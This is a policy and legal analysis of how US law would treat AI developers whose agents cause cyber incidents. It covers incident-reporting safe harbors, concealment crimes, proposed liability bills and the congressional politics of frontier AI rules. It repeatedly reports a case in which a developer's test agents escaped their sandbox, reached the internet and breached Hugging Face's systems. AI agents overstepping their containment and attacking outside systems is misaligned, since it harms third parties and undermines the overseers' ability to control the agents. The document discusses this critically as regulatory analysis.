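CIRCIA does not fully protect AI developers that report incidents. The government may use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes "arising out of" the incident. Congress presumably had outside hackers in mind, but when a developer's own agents caused the incident, the suspect could be the company that filed the report. Prosecutors could not show the report to a jury, but they could use it to decide which records to subpoena.

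Aviation's system of confidential reports to NASA is more generous. It is open to mechanics and controllers as well as pilots, and NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension when:

- the violation was inadvertent;
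- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, so neither kind gets the system's protection.

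If the same rules applied to AI developers, OpenAI could have reported the first escapes in May without penalty, provided that its agents had harmed nobody. It would have had no protection for the attack on Hugging Face, because that was the equivalent of an accident. The waiver might also not have covered the escape in early July if an agency had already found a violation in May. NASA's system is designed for individuals, but the FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies. They can avoid a fine by reporting an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stopping it immediately and carrying out a repair plan that the FAA accepts. A safe harbor for AI developers could copy these conditions, which would have required OpenAI to agree on repairs with an agency before relying on the waiver in July.

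Companies that report their own crimes already have a limited safe harbor. Under a policy the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, prosecutors decline to charge a company that promptly and voluntarily reports its misconduct to them, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A blog post doesn't count as a report, and a filing with another agency generally wouldn't either. The policy does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

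Federal courts also generally exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence. Without that rule, companies might hesitate to make repairs before trial. Hugging Face therefore could not easily use OpenAI's new monitoring to prove that the old monitoring was careless. It would have a better chance with OpenAI's estimate that the new system would have caught the agents a day before the breach, because many courts do not apply the rule to analyses of what went wrong.

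### Does immunity excuse carelessness?

Critics can argue that these protections let a careless company escape liability by filing reports. If reporting each early warning had cancelled OpenAI's liability, the company would have had less reason to repair its network properly, and Hugging Face might have had to bear its own losses.

The objection is strong against immunity for the conduct itself, but much weaker against a rule that only keeps the report out of court. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could still prove OpenAI's carelessness from server logs, messages and witnesses. It would lose only the report, which might not exist without the protection. Reporting near misses would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it had no warning, since officials would know about the earlier incidents.

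Evidence that investigators find because of a report is harder to deal with. When the government compels a person to testify under immunity, the Constitution bars prosecutors from using anything derived from the testimony. In 1990, an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, partly because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress doesn't have to give them this protection. CIRCIA excludes the report but leaves the company's ordinary records available, which seems like the better compromise.

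A penalty waiver is easier to justify for a first, accidental near miss than for anything that harms an outsider. A broader waiver would mostly help companies that had already had several warnings, as OpenAI had by July.

### When concealment is already a crime

The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, shows that the law limits how far a company's staff can go to conceal a breach. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC about an earlier breach at Uber. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again. He had Uber pay them through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people who report flaws, and later misled Uber's new chief executive about the second break-in.

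A judge sentenced Sullivan in 2023 to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Uber avoided prosecution through a 2022 agreement in which it admitted that its staff had concealed the breach. Prosecutors credited the company because its new managers had investigated and disclosed the breach.

Sullivan's conviction for misprision depended on the hackers having committed a felony under the CFAA. He argued that Uber had authorised their access after the fact by signing agreements with them, but the appeals court rejected this. If nobody at an AI company intended its agents to break in, the company could make a stronger argument that there was no felony to conceal. A manager who hid an agent's attack might therefore not be guilty of misprision, even if they deliberately deleted the logs.

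That manager would still face a serious risk of prosecution under other laws, which do not require an underlying felony. Sullivan's other conviction was for obstructing a pending FTC proceeding, under a statute that also prohibits obstructing congressional inquiries. A separate law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records in order to impede a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. Lying to federal investigators is also a crime.

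OpenAI therefore could not have deleted its agents' transcripts without legal risk once it expected an investigation. If Hawley's subcommittee opens a formal inquiry, knowingly giving a false answer to any of his 16 questions could also be a crime, although declining to answer a letter is not.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at about the time of the hearing. The bill would amend the CFAA to cover both the operators and the developers of AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse described it a day later as a planned bill.

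A Taiwanese news report gives the clearest account of the two tests (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

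The separate tests make sense when different people build and use an agent. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the hearing that a model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and helped attempt more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. The attacker is already guilty under the CFAA. The bill would also let prosecutors ask whether the model's developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent such use.

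OpenAI was both operator and developer in July, so both tests would apply. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not punish the July breach, but it could apply to a similar breach after enactment.

The result under the operator test depends on where the final text puts the word "knowing". If prosecutors had to prove OpenAI knew that its agents would damage someone's systems, they would probably fail, because the company didn't link the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. In Roll Call's paraphrase, Hawley has described the test more broadly, as liability for users' "reckless deployment". The case would be strong under that version, because OpenAI restarted the tests after repeated escapes. Hugging Face's clean-up costs would count as loss.

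The developer test would be easier to apply. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. As models improve, almost every frontier developer will meet that part of the test. The case would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. A jury would weigh the repairs OpenAI made before the restart against the missing filters and monitoring. It could decide either way, but OpenAI would probably find it hard to persuade a jury that the restart was reasonable.

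The bill would therefore close much of the gap that makes a CFAA case over the breach so unlikely today. It would also make carelessness a crime, which federal law rarely does, although the Clean Water Act punishes negligent pollution with up to a year in prison. Murphy has said executives could face prison if their products cause damage.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would make the conflict with disclosure much worse. At present, an engineer who writes that the team ignored a warning gives a plaintiff evidence but doesn't describe a federal hacking crime. Under the bill, the same statement could help prove one. Ohm's comparison with a confession would then be accurate, and the engineer would have a constitutional right to say nothing. If Congress passes the bill, it will need to pair the bill with a reporting duty that protects what people report.

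### Reasonable safeguards without a federal standard

No binding federal standard defines reasonable safeguards for AI agents, so judges and juries would have to decide case by case what counts as reasonable. They would probably begin with what other developers do, but a developer could follow common practice and still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. The judge wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a useful device.

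The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA would be the obvious benchmark for judging conduct after its publication. The standards that NIST would write under the Stop Rogue AI Act could eventually provide another. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). That power would let an official examine safeguards before an incident, rather than leaving a jury to judge them afterwards.

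Stanciuc describes the Hawley-Murphy test as requiring reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which could mean limiting the skills themselves or preventing unauthorised break-ins. Under the first reading, a good sandbox might not satisfy the test, and a developer could hesitate to build a model that is excellent at finding flaws for defenders. Under the second, the developer could keep the skills and control how the model uses them.

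A flexible standard has advantages in a field that changes this quickly, but people facing prison are entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids, and "reasonable" gives little warning when there is no agreement on good practice. Ohio's data breach law suggests a compromise. Since 2018, it has given companies a defence to some lawsuits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Congress could give developers a similar defence for following the October guidance, which would encourage them to adopt it without legally requiring them to. The defence would need an expiry date or regular updates.

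### Would reports supply the evidence?

Reports made under other laws would give prosecutors less evidence than they might expect. Courts could not admit a CIRCIA report or, in general, one made under Moran's bill. They could admit a FRONTIER Act report, but it might be too short to reveal much about the safeguards.

Illinois is an exception because its attorney general will receive incident reports starting in 2027 and could bring a case over the same incident under the Hawley-Murphy bill. A developer's lawyer would review such a report with that possibility in mind.

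Published safety frameworks may be more useful to prosecutors than incident reports. California already requires companies to publish these frameworks, and the June House draft would have required them nationally, according to ArcaMax. A company that promised to monitor its agents and didn't would struggle to argue that its safeguards were reasonable, though companies can protect themselves by promising less, as they can in FTC deception cases.

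The best evidence would still come from the developer's own records. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, recommended at the hearing that developers preserve their agents' written reasoning (Roll Call). A duty to preserve these records would not require anyone to write an admission of wrongdoing. The records would help engineers understand an escape, and a court could use them to determine when staff had a chance to notice it.

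### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm from their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care.

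Such a rule would help Hugging Face greatly, because the company would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but not what anyone at OpenAI knew or whether the sandbox was good enough. The draft addresses a problem that the law professor Gabriel Weil described to Bloomberg. He said agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no ...". His statement is too broad for a case like this one, because Hugging Face has plausible claims in negligence and contract, though those claims are slow and uncertain.

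Ohm's proposal for strict liability is narrower. According to LaCasse, it would cover serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident, so it would not help Hugging Face. Ohm also suggested letting people sue under the CFAA when an agent attacks them. The Act already lets some victims sue, so this would matter mainly if it removed the need to prove intent.

The main argument against the CLAIM Act's approach is that developers do not control everything an agent does. A business may give an agent careless instructions or far more access than it needs. If the developer always pays, the business has less reason to be careful. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. This objection does not apply to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was the user.

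Strict liability would also change what a developer has reason to hide. OpenAI could admit that its staff had ignored warnings without adding much to its liability, except perhaps for punitive damages. But it would have a strong reason not to admit that the agents were its own. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI found the link, and a victim cannot sue a developer it cannot identify. The CLAIM Act would therefore work best alongside a duty to tell the victim, which none of the published reporting bills includes.

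## The arguments for and against binding federal rules

OpenAI has asked for a duty to notify victims, which those reporting bills leave out. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), urged Congress on 9 September 2026 to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted rules that depend on what a model can do and that cover shared tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports. He also argued that developers should have to monitor their models for conduct that breaks the limits people set. Under his proposal, a developer would owe another organisation "prompt written notice" if a model in development or testing bypassed that organisation's security controls and materially accessed,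 altered or destroyed its protected systems or data.

Lehane endorsed no federal bill and said OpenAI was still working out which other incidents developers should report. The notice duty would have changed little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company within a day of finding the link. It might have led OpenAI to warn the Australian government sooner, depending on when OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach. It would not have covered an agent that reached the internet without permission and went no further, so OpenAI would not have had to report most of what its staff saw in May.

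### The case for binding rules

Developers know far more about their models than the government does, and Lehane concedes that they "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. The July breach is good evidence of this gap in knowledge, because only OpenAI could connect the attack with its own agents.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that officials already review the models. Axios (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as confirming that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. The process was voluntary, he said, "But we of course did it." This shows that a large developer will cooperate when asked. But officials learn little about what a research prototype is doing in a test run by reviewing a different model before its release.

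A general duty to report incidents would also spread the risks of disclosure across all developers, so that no company would be singled out for reporting. Those risks now fall on the companies that disclose. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke on 29 September for a bill to regulate frontier developers, he cited incidents that the companies had themselves disclosed.

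A company that never looks for incidents would still have nothing to report. To address this, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest laboratories.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, argued that companies may withdraw voluntary promises when money is at stake. He asked whether anyone trusts firms heading for the largest share offerings in history to "voluntarily regulate themselves" at the expense of their value. Anthropic went public seven weeks later, and OpenAI has started the paperwork to do the same.

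When reporters asked President Trump why the technology leaders deserved trust, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." A better argument for trusting them is that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, at its own expense, though no law required it to. Federal duties can also prove weak in practice. The Biden administration never finished its reporting rule for AI developers, and CISA is more than a year late with its reporting rule under CIRCIA. Still, a statute is harder to undo, because repeal takes both chambers of Congress and normally the President's signature, while a company can quickly drop a safety policy on its own.

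People in the industry are among those who argue that states lack the expertise and authority for national security matters. OpenAI calls frontier safety a national security issue because advanced models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. Lehane would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, because assessors may see highly sensitive information and need consistent security standards. The NSA's test of cyber capabilities is classified, and a state emergency office has no general right to the results.

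This is a strong reason for Congress to act, but a weak reason to stop the states in the meantime. Lehane himself wants the states to continue until Congress acts. A California official also doesn't need a security clearance to read a report that an agent left its sandbox on a certain date.

### The case against binding rules, or for waiting

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Juan Londono (2026) argues for light-touch regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He accepts that legislation could address "core concerns" but wants it to do so without sacrificing innovation. In an earlier Washington Examiner column, he warned against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits. He added that responding to every advance with panic and heavier regulation is not much of a policy.

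The history of the computing-power threshold supports his argument. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes "frontier" as "a moving relative benchmark", and a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations may already miss some of the most capable models. But a law can define the event that triggers a duty instead of the model. Lehane's notice duty depends on unauthorised entry into someone else's systems, a concept federal hacking law has used since the 1980s, so its wording could outlast several generations of models.

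Critics can also argue that the agencies are not equipped to enforce binding rules. Trahan, who wants them to have more power, concedes that oversight is "only as strong as the people and tools behind it". CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and CAISI was set up to test models by agreement, not to police developers.

How much understaffing matters depends on the rule. A few officials could read short incident reports from a handful of companies, since OpenAI's published list had reached only 19 cases by mid-October. Judging whether a developer's containment will hold requires engineers who could earn far more working for the developer. An understaffed agency could therefore handle incident reports reasonably well but still approve unsafe test environments.

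Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House Judiciary Committee in 2025 that complicated and costly compliance rules are especially hard on small technology firms. He blamed Europe's rules for devastating its digital economy. Stanciuc is similarly suspicious of OpenAI's request, observing that a company asking for regulation usually wants it in a particular form.

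Lehane's answer is to confine the rules to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. That would protect start-ups, though not a newcomer about to join the handful. But the voluntary system has the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit them for the government's review. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have official approval. Under a published law, a small developer would at least know which rules applied to it.

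The argument against binding rules that has the most political support is that they would make American companies lose their lead over Chinese ones. In May, Trump refused to sign an earlier version of his executive order on frontier models, even though that version was also voluntary. PBS News quoted him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that a moratorium would make the country "lose our edge to China". Some Democrats agree. Rep. Sam Liccardo of California wrote before the midterms that slowing innovation would ensure that "China writes the rules for the next century".

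Chinese open-weight models are indeed gaining customers among American companies, according to *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. But Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and most of the federal bills would not impose one. Filing a report takes a developer's staff hours or days. A bill that Senator Mark Warner offered in September would have taken developers more time, because it required them to give a federal board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

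Trahan considers the China argument "debunked", because California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and the state is still home to many of the leading companies. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because SB 53 requires little, has been in force for less than a year, and could slow companies down without driving them out of the state. California's experience suggests that a light reporting duty is manageable, but a strict containment rule might not be.

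The administration argues that existing law is enough. Trump wrote in September that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June executive order, contrasts industry cooperation with the "top-down" approach of the Biden years and directs prosecutors to use the hacking laws.

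US officials made this case to G20 technology ministers at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told them that policymakers "do not need to approach each innovation in isolation". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, opposed a new regulatory body and said that "a thicket of laws" already applied, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). According to the Reuters report, these goals largely match those of the biggest AI companies. At the same meeting, however, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked governments to set up safety tests.

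Sacks is right that many laws apply, but few of them would have helped in July. The main hacking offences require intent, and federal reporting rules generally place the duty to report on the victim. Under the Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers adopted in a joint statement at Chapel Hill (G20, 2026), governments should apply existing rules where appropriate and focus new ones on novel matters "that existing frameworks cannot address". An intruder that no human directed, running on the servers of a company that did not know about it, is plausibly such a matter.

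The White House has not published its review framework, so it is hard to judge whether the voluntary instruments fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress needs the full text while it works on its own rules. The accord is at least partly public, but its signatories left room for turning it into law, so it gives little support to the case against ever legislating.

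### Disagreements of fact and of value

Evidence could narrow the part of this dispute that concerns what would happen under a given rule. The most useful test is whether a duty to report would have changed anything in July. Such a duty would have produced a report before the breach only if it covered near misses or unauthorised internet access.

That report would have helped only if an official had read it, asked about the network and persuaded OpenAI to delay, and each of those steps is doubtful. The duty might also have worked inside the company. A legal deadline would have forced somebody fairly senior to decide within days whether the escapes counted as near-misses, and that person could have stopped the tests without federal involvement. But if executives were already dismissing safety warnings, as the New York Times reported, the company might have filed a two-sentence report and continued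 testing. On balance, a near-miss rule would have improved the odds of a delay, but nobody can say by how much.

The burden of binding rules is also partly a factual question. Monitoring takes computing power that a competitor under no such duty could save, but nobody has shown how much this would reduce the American lead. The signatories are due to have hired outside auditors by the end of December 2026, which will be an early test of whether companies keep their promises without a law.

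Better evidence would not settle the rest of the disagreement. Someone could accept that a report in May would have prevented the breach and still oppose the duty to report, because they consider an occasional break-in with limited damage acceptable in exchange for faster progress. Others could support the duty even if they thought the report would have made no difference, because they believe the public is entitled to know what these companies are running.

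People also disagree about whether to worry more about the power of private laboratories or that of the government. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power in private laboratories. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that Warner's bill would give too much authority to the Commerce Department and its new board, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". The Center for American Progress favours judicial review and congressional overrides of any attempt to restrict a model. A bill could include those safeguards, so this disagreement may be easier to negotiate than the one about speed.

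### Why no bill had passed by December 2026

Trump's opposition did much to block binding federal rules, though no bill reached him to veto. In mid-September he called the concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill he might reject. Johnson said companies could "self-police". Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

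The administration had not settled its own position either, so members of Congress negotiating with it would have struggled to know what it wanted. Axios reported in September that the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were competing for control of AI policy. Officials were still debating a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

**Preemption was the obvious basis for a compromise.** Many Republicans and much of the industry want one national rule in place of state laws, and many Democrats want a national rule with some force. Cruz says federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes displacing state law if the federal standard is too weak. In principle, a strong enough federal standard that replaced state laws would satisfy both.

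The bargain has been hard to reach partly because the first attempts offered the states' defenders nothing. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan, the White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defence bill, before Trump issued his order against state AI laws. This history gives Democrats reason to doubt that a promised federal standard would be strong. Trahan's own bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte has lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because of its preemption clause.

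States have meanwhile kept legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that they returned with narrower bills after governors stopped broader ones. Each new law gives developers another reason to want a deal that includes preemption, but it also creates another group of legislators whose work that deal would undo. Because the three frontier laws are so similar, complying with all of them burdens developers less than the word "patchwork" implies.

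**Committees and departments.** The bills also differ on which department should be in charge. Some would give the main role to the Commerce Department and one to Homeland Security, while a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models. Different committees oversee those departments, so the choice of regulator also determines which members of Congress control the subject. There are serious policy reasons for the choice too. Trahan prefers Commerce because its work would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

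In the Senate, Cruz has been working on another bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cantwell was not part of those talks in September. On 29 September, Warner tried to bypass the committees by asking the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz blocked it, saying that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Schatz wanted the Senate to return to the subject between the election and the start of the new Congress. No frontier AI bill had passed by early December.

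### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January 2027 they will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. They can also block nominees and use spending negotiations to press the White House.

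The subpoena power that comes with Democrats' new committee chairs is their quickest way to pursue the questions left over from July. Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects that power to change congressional oversight. A committee could demand the internal messages that show who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July, and the President can't veto a subpoena. A new law is harder to pass because Trump keeps his veto over any federal legislation, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

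The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

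Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, will pass in early 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it because the defeat could discredit the advisers who opposed regulation and because AI companies are softening their opposition. Londono expects the same veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Londono's reasoning assumes less change, since Trump has not publicly signalled that he wants a strict law. But OpenAI's request in September shows that at least one company has softened its opposition, as Hashim says.

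The election also changes the bargaining over preemption. Democrats need fewer Republican votes in Congress, so they have less reason to offer broad preemption there, but they may have to offer it to the President in return for his signature. Trahan's plans suggest that the opening proposal will be demanding. She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to cover near misses and to let the government order a developer to correct specific problems or pause a model. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state rules will survive even if a federal standard passes.

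Congress could try to get AI provisions past a veto by attaching them to the annual defence authorisation bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. In January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of that bill, the only override of his first term. The fiscal 2026 act required the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to put them into contracts. These requirements cover systems the department acquires, so they would not normally apply to a research prototype in a company's own test. The fiscal 2027 bill is not publicly known to include any duty on developers to contain agents or report their escapes. The new majority's first chance to write a defence bill from the start will be the fiscal 2028 bill, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027.
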